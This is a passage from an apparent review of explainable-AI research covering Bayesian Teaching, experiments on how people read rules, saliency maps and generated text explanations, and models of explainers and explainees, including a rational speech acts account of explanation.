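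A stronger explanation can also help. If the bank guarantees that no closer counterfactual exists, the applicant knows that every smaller change would still lead to a refusal. Practical search methods rarely give this guarantee. More explanations of the same kind don't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). Better presentation doesn't help either, because it can't supply missing information.

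By the time the applicant earns the £45,000 in the counterfactual, she will also have held her job for longer, so her new application won't match the input that the counterfactual describes. Without some knowledge of how the model behaves between the two inputs, the explanation guarantees nothing about the outcome of that application.

These results concern only what a recipient can conclude with certainty, but people usually also consider what is likely. A recipient who thinks that smooth models are more likely than jagged ones can reasonably change her expectations after seeing a gradient, even if she can't rule out any set of predictions. Bayesian Teaching represents such expectations as the explainee's prior beliefs, while Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work. Their positive results are also modest, since an explanation counts as informative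 even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

The set F depends on what the recipient knows. The same gradient can therefore inform an engineer who knows how quickly the model's slope can change but be useless to an applicant who doesn't. A bank could partly fix this by stating the depth of its trees along with its SHAP values, but it would then have to explain to the applicant why the depth matters.

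### Ease of reading and complexity

Designers must also choose what to show. Examples let people use their ability to recognise patterns, but people have to work out what the examples have in common. A mask can show where a classifier found evidence but, as Müller notes, not what the classifier did with it. Weights are easy to rank, but readers have to add them up to get a prediction. Readers can follow a rule or a small decision tree step by step. Generated text can describe any of these, but it can also introduce reasons that the underlying analysis doesn't support.

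Yang and colleagues separate two easily confused properties of an explanation's form: how well it suits human perception and thought, and how complex it is. People interpret risks more accurately when they see them as natural frequencies, such as "30 out of 100 similar applicants defaulted", than when they see the same information as conditional probabilities. Improvements of this sort take no extra effort from the reader. Complexity does take effort to process, but it may be needed to convey a complex target. The right amount depends on the target and the reader, and experts can usually handle more complexity in their own field.

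Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied these effects in the most detail, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that an AI system used them to recommend food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was correct. Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept 367 of the 900 in the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions.

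The experiments varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts (combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, sometimes under their own names), and how often conditions were repeated. Each extra concept added about 6 seconds to the response time, compared with about 1 second for each extra line. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. Naming a concept and defining it separately made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than writing it out within the rules, possibly because the separate definitions made it harder to scan the rules for the relevant line.

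None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so any difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden errors that ordinary users would make. Participants did, however, make more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on prediction questions.

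Yang and colleagues praise the design but say the results are hard to interpret because the study didn't account for the trade-off between the drawbacks and benefits of complexity. This criticism seems right, because the rules in every condition described the imaginary system completely, so a longer explanation couldn't describe it more accurately. The experiments measure the burden complexity places on a reader but can't show when the benefits outweigh it.

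*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) similarly found that when people worked through real models by hand, they took longer on models that needed more operations. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. They answered "what if" questions much faster than they simulated the whole model, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants took longer on counterfactual questions than on predictions. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Lage and colleagues always chose a change that moved the alien to a different rule, so participants had to work through the rules twice. In the other study, people seem to have looked only at what the change affected.

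### Text compared with pictures

Large language models have made it easy to turn SHAP values into a paragraph, and recent studies comparing such text with charts have found that people generally prefer the text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found narratives more convincing than the original output in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026), respondents rated stories above SHAP plots for accessibility, context and coherence. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added text to SHAP plots and found that laypeople felt they understood much more, especially when the text was tailored to their situation. Tailoring made little difference to experts.

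People's sense that they understand an explanation is weak evidence that they do. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of drawing local explanations on the same seven loan scenarios and reports that comprehension and trust were inversely related, so people may trust a format more even though they understand it less.

Results on performance measures are more mixed. Martens and colleagues found that narratives tended to greatly improve objective understanding of the model's reasoning. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people judged the credibility of news and social media posts more accurately with text explanations than with graphical ones. However, it warns that generated explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system.

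In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from explanations in a preregistered trial with 271 participants. A system recommended a restaurant to a group of five using one of three rules, such as choosing the restaurant with the highest total rating. Participants saw no explanation, a sentence describing the rule, or that sentence with a bar chart. They then predicted recommendations for new groups, answered counterfactual questions and looked for errors.

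| Task | No explanation | Text | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the recommendation | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Answering counterfactual questions | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Detecting errors | 82% | 91% | 84% |

These differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant overall (p = 0.23), and neither were the differences in how well people thought they understood. The trial was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it can't exclude a small advantage for text. It also had no group that saw only the chart. Everyone could see the group's ratings and the system's choices during training, and many participants without an explanation probably worked out the rule from those.

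*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether narratives help readers predict how a model's output would change. Accuracy was 57.9% with both a narrative and SHAP values and 53.3% with SHAP values alone, but the difference was again not significant. The readers were two language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

People therefore fairly consistently rate text higher, but its effect on what they can do varies from study to study. This may partly be because changing the form often also changes the target. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, on tabular data and on text, that compared examples of similar cases with saliency, which highlights features. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. But examples also teach people about the task itself, while saliency mostly concerns the model, so the experiments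 don't isolate the effect of form.

### Which forms can carry which targets

Bayesian Teaching compares the modelled recipient's conclusion with the target, so the two must be of the same kind. According to Yang and colleagues, a target about the model's predictions can be combined with any form of explanation, because every modelled recipient can be made to output predictions. For example, a designer could create a new method by fitting Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree to LIME's target, the decision boundary near one input.

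Latent variables are more restrictive targets. When the target is the mean position of "happy" in the PLDA classifier's space, the modelled recipient must produce a position in the same space. Another PLDA model can do this when given three photographs. A decision tree that sorts photographs by emotion has no mean positions, so there is nothing to compare with the target. Yang and colleagues conclude that both the explanation and the recipient's way of reasoning must then come from models with the same parametric form.

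A designer could try to avoid the restriction by having the tree match the classifier's predictions instead, but that changes the target. Suppose a classifier assigns each face to the nearer of two means on a line, at −1 and 1. Moving the means to −2 and 2 leaves the boundary at 0, so every face keeps its label. Someone could therefore predict every label without knowing where the classifier places a typical happy face.

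Explanations of mechanisms are restricted in a similar way. A lookup table of all 81 possible inputs to the shape-matching task would give the same outputs as the algorithm that checks whether each pair matches, without checking any pairs. SHAP values and counterfactuals computed only from outputs would be identical for both. An explanation of the mechanism has to include the intermediate steps, and evidence for it has to come from inside the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even a perfect match under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each step, unless the analysis also assigns the steps to particular parts of the network.

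Yang and colleagues' claim that prediction targets work with any form of explanation means only that a designer can calculate how well each candidate explanation conveys the target. Every candidate may convey it badly. Suppose a model approves applicants who have either a guarantor or a long credit history, but refuses those who have both or neither. The effect of a guarantor then depends on the applicant's credit history, so adding a fixed weight for each factor cannot reproduce all four decisions. A designer can still search for the best weights, but a short rule would convey the model's behaviour exactly.

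## The explainee model

Calculating how well an explanation conveys its target requires a model of the person who receives it. The model must include a prior, which describes what she believes about the AI before seeing the explanation, and a rule for how the explanation changes that belief.

Suppose two people look at a photograph of a barn and have to guess whether an image classifier called it "barn" or "flagpole". The first considers both answers equally likely. The second expects the classifier to answer "barn", as she would, and gives "flagpole" a probability of 20%. Both then see a saliency map that, in their view, is four times as likely to accompany the answer "flagpole" as the answer "barn". By Bayes' rule, the first person now gives "flagpole" a probability of 80%, but the second gives it only 50%. A designer who ignored their priors would expect the map to work equally well for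 both, because they interpret it in the same way.

An explicit model doesn't have to use Bayes' rule. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) defines a "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief, after seeing a language model f answer question x′, that f will answer another question x correctly. The function can represent Bayesian updating or any other habit of generalising. It also shows how a model that beats another on every question can still do worse in practice, because people may generalise from its answers so badly that they use it for the questions it gets wrong.

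Most explanation methods contain nothing so specific. Often the only component that concerns the reader is a sparsity penalty, which lowers an explanation's score for each extra feature, rule or region. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, object that this ignores how people draw inferences. In the barn photograph, a map that highlights only the weathervane can be as sparse as one that highlights only the roof, but the first suggests "flagpole" and the second suggests "barn". The penalty is the same for both maps because it depends only on the explanation, not on what people infer from it.

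### Belief projection in the 2021 experiment

Yang, Vong and colleagues tested an explicit explainee model on 631 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants were told that a "robot" had been trained to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and they had to guess which of two labels it would choose for a photograph. The robot was ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Each person answered 150 of these questions without feedback. The classifier was right about 50 of the photographs and wrong about 100. When it was wrong, the options were the true label and the classifier's label, so someone who recognised a barn, for example, and chose "barn" got the question wrong.

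The experiment had 15 conditions, which differed in three ways. The labels were either real names or "Category A" and "Category B". Participants saw no example images, four helpful ones, or four whose predicted helpfulness varied at random. They saw either no saliency maps, maps drawn as a coloured overlay, or maps that blurred the unimportant regions. This gives 18 combinations, but Yang, Vong and colleagues left out the three with neither names nor examples because people could only have guessed.

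| | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and saliency maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity over all images | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Fidelity when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Fidelity when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Both groups in the table saw real label names. Someone who recognised every image and always expected the classifier to agree would score 100% when it was right, 0% when it was wrong and 33% overall. The group without explanations came closer to this pattern than to guessing or to perfect prediction. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this tendency to expect agreement "belief projection", and conclude that explanations improve fidelity by weakening it. The explanations did not remove it, since people with full explanations still did worse than a coin toss when the classifier was wrong.

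The overall gain also depends on the unusually high number of errors. If fidelity on right and wrong answers stayed the same, explanations would raise overall fidelity only when the classifier was wrong about more than roughly 36% of images. If it was wrong about 10%, explanations would lower overall fidelity from 80% to 75%. They could still be worth showing in that case, because missing an error may do far more harm than doubting a correct answer.

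Saliency maps and examples helped in different cases. Across all conditions, the maps raised fidelity when the classifier was wrong and lowered it when the classifier was right, and how they were drawn made no significant difference. Helpful examples raised fidelity more than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly more when it was wrong. The examples helped most with unfamiliar categories. Someone who knows little about dogs could use them to learn how a Yorkshire terrier differs from a silky terrier. A map is more useful to someone who already knows what barns and flagpoles look like, because she can see from it that the classifier focused on the weathervane.

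The examples were chosen using a model of the recipient. Given two images from each category, the model measured how well the photograph fitted each pair. It then calculated its probability of reaching the classifier's answer by dividing the fit with the classifier's chosen category by the sum of the two fits. Helpful sets scored above 0.8, while random sets were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a separate study, people slightly preferred helpful sets to random ones and clearly preferred them to misleading ones.

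The modelled recipient's score predicted human fidelity when the classifier was right (a coefficient of 0.77 on the log-odds scale) but not when it was wrong (−0.01). Besides the parameters that the recipient shares with the classifier, one reason may be that its calculation starts with both categories equally likely, so it has no opinion of its own about the photograph to project onto the classifier. This omission does little harm when the classifier is right, because good examples and people's own opinions point to the same answer, but when the classifier is wrong they conflict, and the model includes only the examples. The 2022 paper similarly criticises the earlier work for arguing that people treat an AI like any other agent but leaving this idea out of its formal model.

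### Projection or trust in the AI?

The 2021 results don't show that people project their own beliefs, because a participant who thinks that image classifiers are usually right would also choose the true label. Yang, Vong and colleagues found that people anticipated correct answers better, and errors worse, when the categories were familiar. Trust in the classifier would also produce this pattern, because someone who can't tell two terriers apart can't work out which answer a reliable classifier would give. The experiment also used the true label as a stand-in for participants' opinions instead of asking them to classify the photographs themselves.

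Questions with no correct answer separate the two explanations better. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. He and colleagues model the prediction as

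predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (actual AI choice − average human choice)

Here ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how well they anticipate its differences from people in general. Someone with accurate beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose a participant gives away 10 tokens, people give 30 on average and the AI gives 50. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, she would expect the AI to give 25.

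In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions were highly correlated with the participants' own choices. He and colleagues found no evidence that experience with generative AI substantially reduced this. When another 300 people predicted what other participants would choose, they projected their own choices to a similar degree, which supports the idea that people reason about an AI much as they do about another person.

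Some correlation would be reasonable even without bias, because a person's own choice is evidence of what people typically choose, and participants knew that the chatbot was acting for a human. The experiment also concerned preferences rather than perception. Still, it suggests that trust in the AI's accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The group behind the 2021 study repeated the image task with 160 people and a new set of 89 trials. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, included "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently get wrong. Their regression coefficients imply the following fidelity for a typical participant:

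| Type of image | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Belief projection and the benefit of saliency maps for errors both appeared again. The saliency result also fits Müller's review, where saliency maps helped people in tasks about the AI mostly when it was wrong. The result for examples replicated less clearly. A modelled recipient had rated all the examples here as helpful, yet they made people worse at anticipating correct answers. The two results may be compatible, because the 2021 study found helpful examples better than random ones, whereas Folke and colleagues compared them with no examples.

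### A theory of how people read saliency maps

The 2022 theory gives the explainee a prior and replaces the neural network with a psychological account of how people interpret saliency maps. It assumes that a person compares the map she sees with the maps she would draw to justify each possible answer.

The prior, P(c|x), is the probability that people expect the AI to label image x as c when they have no explanation. Yang and colleagues measured it directly by asking one group of participants to predict the AI's answers without saliency maps. Other participants then marked the regions of each image that were important for a given label, and the researchers averaged these marks to produce a "projected" map for that label.

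The next step measures how similar the AI's saliency map, e, is to the projected map for each label. Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two maps highlight the same regions in the same proportions and 0 if they have no highlighted regions in common. The likelihood of seeing the map if the AI's answer was c is proportional to

exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. It is the only quantity that Yang and colleagues fitted to the data. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior:

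P(c|e, x) = p(e|c, x) P(c|x) / Σ p(e|c′, x) P(c′|x)

The sum runs over the two labels participants can choose from. For one image in the experiment, the labels were "toaster" and "quill". The AI answered "quill", but people without an explanation tended to expect "toaster". Suppose the priors are 0.7 for "toaster" and 0.3 for "quill", the saliency map has a similarity of 0.4 to the projected map for "toaster" and 0.7 to the one for "quill", and λ is 5. The likelihoods are then proportional to 0.050 and 0.223. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.035 and 0.067, so the probability of "quill" rises from 30% to 66%.

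With two labels, only the difference between the similarities matters. A map that resembles both drawings equally leaves the prior unchanged, even if it looks good. This may help explain why, as Müller reports, metrics that compare saliency maps with regions that people selected usually fail to predict how useful the maps are. When the AI is wrong, a map that closely matches what people would draw for the true label makes them more confident in the wrong prediction.

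The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's "universal law of generalization", under which people become exponentially less likely to extend a property from one thing to another as the psychological distance between them increases. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested this law with 605,019 judgements about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. In some of these, participants learned that one animal had a certain enzyme and judged how likely another was to have it. An exponential curve fitted the data very well. This supports the 2022 theory only indirectly, because Marjieh and colleagues derived psychological distances from people's judgements, while Yang and colleagues calculate similarity from pixels.

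### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues used 89 images, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. After exclusions, 41 people predicted ResNet-50's answers without saliency maps and 46 predicted them with maps. Another 65 people drew maps for the true labels and 72 drew maps for the alternative labels. Without an explanation, people expected the AI to give the true label 73% of the time.

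| | People without a map | People with a map | Theory's prediction with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| AI right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The theory reproduces the pattern without information about whether the AI was right. Across individual images, its predicted fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual fidelity, although Yang and colleagues did not preregister this analysis.

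They had preregistered comparisons with three reduced versions of the theory, and fitted λ on 88 images at a time to predict the remaining one. A version that used only the prior, ignoring the saliency map, had a mean squared error 0.014 higher than the full theory's. Replacing cosine similarity with the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences raised the error by 0.005. The third version replaced the exponential with a curve that doesn't consistently fall as the maps become less similar, which raised the error by 0.015, about as much as ignoring the saliency map did.

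On 33 of the 89 images, people predicted the AI less accurately with the saliency map than without it. According to the theory, this happens whenever the map looks more like a justification for the answer the AI didn't give. Even a faithful map can look this way, for instance when the AI reaches the right answer by looking at something odd. Some of the 33 drops are probably due to chance, because the standard error for one image can reach 11 percentage points with groups of this size. Still, a theory that can predict harm would let designers withhold or replace a bad explanation before anyone sees it.

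### How much the measured prior explains

Much of the 0.86 correlation comes from the prior, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that the theory describes how people read saliency maps. People's fidelity is high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong, with or without a map. Their answers without maps therefore predict many of their answers with maps.

Yang and colleagues don't report the correlation for the prior alone, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Their regression on fidelity explains 65% of the variation across images and conditions, and the effect of the maps on fidelity has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If the unexplained variation is similar in both conditions, the correlation between people's fidelity with and without maps would be about 0.8. This is an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation, so it isn't strictly comparable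 with the headline figure of 0.86, but it suggests that the likelihood adds only a little to that figure.

The likelihood appears more useful when measured by mean squared error. The maps changed fidelity by 8 percentage points on average, which, together with the standard deviation, implies an error of about 0.035 for the prior alone. The full theory lowers this by 0.014, or roughly 40%, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.024. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise that no theory could remove. The likelihood therefore seems to capture a substantial part of what the maps changed, even though most of the differences between images existed before anyone saw a map.

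The theory also takes the prior as given and doesn't predict what people will expect from an AI, so each new image requires one group to make predictions without explanations and others to draw maps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the need for human drawings makes the theory hard to scale. But researchers could use the same data to test any saliency method on those images.

Averaging the drawings also hides differences between readers. To remove inattentive participants, Yang and colleagues excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the consensus, including 95 of the 160 who drew maps for the true labels. A stricter threshold gave almost the same results. But the theory still describes what an average reader expects to see, and an expert who looks for different features might interpret the same map differently.

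Other research groups don't appear to have replicated the 2022 test. More recent explainee models have mostly moved on to other kinds of explanation.

### Modelling people's reasoning strategies

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from a table of five features. Some saw signed feature attributions, which show whether each feature pushed the output towards one label or the other. Others saw importance scores without a direction, or no explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues then turned the strategies they heard into small programs that work from remembered cases. The programs give more weight to cases similar to the current one and less to older cases, so a case seen four times as long ago has half the weight.

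They then fitted the programs to the answers of 335 people recruited online. People shown signed attributions added up the bars for and against each label, as the four-part scheme assumes the recipient of a SHAP explanation does. Strategies varied much more when the scores were unsigned. In 22–35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, people seemed to ignore the explanation and rely on a few features they had learned to watch. In another 3–7%, they looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the features' values. Omitting the signs makes an explanation simpler, and a sparsity penalty would probably favour it, but it leads people to reason less consistently.

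The evidence for the model is mixed. It assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model or a small neural network did. But on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, it scored only slightly better than the others for importance scores and for no explanation, and worse than the neural network for signed attributions (25.7 against 21.3, where lower is better). Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.988 between the accuracy of simulated and real participants, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulated participants used strategies and parameters fitted to the real ones. The researchers recommend the model for generating hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still require real users.

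In a companion study, *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) modelled how people choose a strategy, assuming that they weigh its chance of being right against the time it takes. Among 340 participants, weights helped most in predicting wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects, and decision rules helped most in predicting whether mushrooms were edible, where the effects were less linear. Participants also found rules much harder to use from memory than to read off the screen. An explainee model that runs a decision tree perfectly, such as the one in Frosst and Hinton's method under the four-part scheme, would miss this difficulty. The study's cognitive model fitted people's answers better than the machine learning alternatives on both measures.

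*See What I Mean?* (2025) distinguishes the legibility, readability and interpretability of an explanation. This can help a designer tell a map whose colours are hard to see from one that is clear but meaningless to the reader. The framework includes the reader's domain knowledge, but it treats understandability as an inherent property of the explanation. That is hard to reconcile with evidence that a map's effect depends on what the reader already expects.

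### Trained agents and language models as recipients

Another approach trains a machine learning model, called an agent, to use explanations, without specifying how people reason. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, give the agent the same information that participants in a user study would see. To test whether SHAP helps people predict a model's output, for example, they train the agent on many inputs, each paired with its SHAP values and the model's output, and then measure the agent's accuracy on new inputs. They train a separate agent for each explanation method and compare the results.

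Large differences between agents matched differences between people in earlier studies and in a new one by Chen and colleagues. They advise researchers to use the agents to choose which explanations to test in a user study, not to replace the study, and warn against reading much into small differences. The agents have no cognitive biases, such as belief projection, so they can show that an explanation contains useful information but not that people will find it. Yang, Folke and Shafto also object that black-box recipients like these don't show designers why an explanation fails, and that nobody knows how well they generalise to new settings.

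*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses a trained agent to estimate how useful explanations are to people. The agent has the same architecture as the model it tries to predict, and the paper measures usefulness by how much the agent's accuracy improves. Like the recipient that Yang, Vong and colleagues built from ResNet-50, this agent may represent people poorly when the model is wrong.

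Language models can serve as the recipient of an explanation without special training. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) replaced participants from an earlier user study with language models and treated each run as a separate participant. *ConSim* (2025) describes a classification task to a language model, shows it examples of a classifier's outputs with or without explanations, and asks it to predict the classifier's outputs for new texts.

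Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, largely reproduced ConSim's ranking of explanation methods, but found that the language models did nearly as well without the explanations. Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so always giving the right label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model that was given only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so it reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of its answers. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor" and counted these against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

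ConSim is meant to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can still score well just by revealing the names. Their test "explanation" stated only which class the classifier chose, so the language model could match Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real method they tested, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including this kind of baseline, testing more of the classifier's errors and using several language models.

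These findings don't necessarily mean that language models are unlike people. People in the 2021 experiment also answered mostly as they would have classified the image themselves, and explanations changed their answers only modestly. It is still unclear whether the same explanations change the answers of both people and models, and in the same direction. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against using language models as substitutes for human participants, partly because different models give substantially different answers. Models also differed somewhat in Poché and colleagues' study, where three of the four gained slightly from explanations but the fourth showed the reverse pattern.

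Testing a stand-in requires people's answers to the same questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models predict a system's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations, so researchers can compare how much each explanation changed each group's predictions. They would also need to analyse the system's errors separately, because a stand-in that resembles people only when the system is right can look accurate overall if errors are rare.

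## The explainer model

Once a designer has chosen the target, the form of the explanation and a model of the recipient, each candidate explanation has a score, P_L. The explainer then needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues decompose show the candidate with the highest score. An explainer could instead draw a candidate at random in proportion to the scores, or average the candidates, as RISE does with its masks.

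### Best, sampled or averaged

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, use a single number, λ, to set how reliably an explainer chooses the highest-scoring explanation. They raise each score to the power λ, then convert the results into probabilities. Suppose a bank has three equally simple explanations for refusing a loan, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. With λ = 1, it chooses them in proportion to their scores, with probabilities of 44%, 41% and 15%. With λ = 10, it chooses the first two with probabilities of 64% and 36%, and almost never chooses the third.

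If the scores are right, the bank should choose the first explanation, which has the highest score. Applicants then reach the target 90% of the time, compared with 79% under sampling. But suppose most applicants misread a term in that explanation, so that only 20% of those who receive it reach the target. Sampling would then be the better choice, because 48% of applicants would still reach the target.

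Choosing the highest-scoring explanation is fragile, partly because a tiny difference in scores can change the choice. Had the first score been 0.84, every applicant would have seen the second explanation. This method also favours candidates that the explainee model overrates, since an inflated score can put a candidate at the top of a large pool. In a pool as large as the PLDA explainer's, even rare errors have many chances to occur. Such errors occurred with the modelled recipient in the 2021 image experiment, which had no belief projection.

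Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that sampling can do better on average when the explainee model may be wrong, and cite Wang and colleagues in support. But Wang and colleagues prove only that when a teacher and learner keep adjusting to each other until neither changes any further, small mismatches between their assumptions change the outcome only slightly. Bayesian Teaching stops after one step, so the proof doesn't cover the sampling that Yang and colleagues have in mind. Wang and colleagues describe one-step methods, including those that sample, as much more sensitive to a wrong estimate of the other party.

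Sampling is also a poor choice when the designer can say exactly what is uncertain. Suppose the bank thinks the first explanation is equally likely to work 90% or 20% of the time. Its average is 55%, so the bank should show everyone the second, which works 85% of the time. Sampling makes more sense when the designer suspects errors but can't say where. Yang and colleagues point out that it also lets researchers test whether high-scoring explanations work better, because people see some low-scoring ones too. A drawback in lending is that two applicants with identical files could receive different explanations.

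Averaging avoids the gamble, but it works only for explanations that can be added together, such as masks, and not for decision rules. The average was also not among the candidates and has no score of its own. Suppose each half of an image contains a goldfish. One classifier answers "goldfish" if it sees either half, and another only if it sees both. If all masks are equally likely, RISE gives both halves a value of 1 for the first classifier and 0.5 for the second. Rescaled for display, the two maps look the same. The smallest mask that keeps the label would distinguish the classifiers, because it reveals half the image for the first and all of it for the second.

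### A speaker who anticipates the listener

All three rules assume that the recipient takes the explanation at face value and that the explainer wants only to bring the recipient to the target. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, change both assumptions. To study why people find some causal explanations better than others, they borrow a framework from linguistics called rational speech acts, which models conversation as people reasoning about each other in layers.

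The first layer is a literal listener, who assigns a probability to each situation that might be the real one. When he hears "because X", he discards every situation in which X was not a cause. The second layer is a speaker, who knows the real situation and anticipates how the listener will interpret each answer. The speaker chooses an answer based on how well it will help the listener act, minus a penalty for the effort of saying and understanding it. The last layer is a pragmatic listener, who considers in which situations the speaker would have chosen those words.

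In Harding and colleagues' main example, Alice returns from a work trip to Rome and Bob asks why she is so tanned. In the model, she has a tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if there was another cause, such as a tanning salon. Five combinations of Rome, sun and the other cause would leave her tanned. Her answer, "Because I was in Rome," is true in only two of them. It was sunny in both, so Bob learns that it was sunny in Rome although Alice didn't mention the weather.

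Suppose that, before seeing the tan, Bob thought there was a 20% chance that Alice had been in Rome, a 50% chance that it had been sunny there and a 10% chance of the other cause, all independent of one another. What she should say depends on what else he knows.

| What Bob knows besides the tan | His estimate that the Roman sun caused it | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | "I was in Rome" |
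| It was sunny in Rome | 71% | "I was in Rome" |
| Alice was in Rome | 91% | "It was sunny there" |
| It rained in Rome all week | 0% | Whatever the other cause was |

In the first three rows, either statement about Rome would raise Bob's estimate to 100%, because both are true in the same two situations. Only the cost term distinguishes them. If Bob knows about the trip and hears about it again, he has to work out the weather for himself.

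The last row shows a limit of the model. Bob can already deduce that there was another cause, but the model has one variable for all other causes, so he can't learn from any answer whether it was a salon or a week at the beach. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that their listener always knows the full list of variables, and that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a new variable.

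They measure how good an explanation m is by how much it improves the listener's choice:

Goodness(m) = Σ π_L(a|m) R(a) − Σ π_Prior(a) R(a)

Here R(a) is the reward for action a in the real situation, π_L(a|m) is the probability that the pragmatic listener takes that action after hearing m, and π_Prior(a) is the probability that the listener takes it without an explanation.

This measure can distinguish between two answers that are equally informative. A thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether fires depend on the thatch, the drought, both together or either one, and he considers all four equally likely. In fact, a fire needs both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one possibility. But Bob has a thatched roof and is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0 to him, and keeping it is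 worth 1 if fires depend only on drought and −1 otherwise.

Suppose Bob takes each answer literally and chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. He replaces the roof with probability 73% after hearing about the thatch, 62% after hearing nothing and 58% after hearing about the drought, so the true statement about the drought is worse for him than silence. This result requires Bob to choose imperfectly, because he would replace the roof in all three cases if he always took the option with the higher expected reward.

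When a speaker doesn't know what decision a listener faces, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to control the outcome, and they score each cause by how often changing it would change the result. Suppose 10% of houses have thatch and droughts occur 60% of the time. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought (60%), while changing the weather makes a difference only for thatched houses (10%), so the speaker should name the thatch. If either is enough, the scores are 40% for the roof and 90% for the weather, so the speaker should name the drought. This matches experiments in which people cite the unusual cause when an outcome requires several causes together and the usual cause when any one of them is enough.

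The pragmatic listener also learns from what the speaker leaves out. For example, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, so he asks Alice what is wrong. She has time to name only one cause and says "because you were late". Bob already knew he was late, but Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it mattered, so he can infer that it didn't and apologise only for being late.

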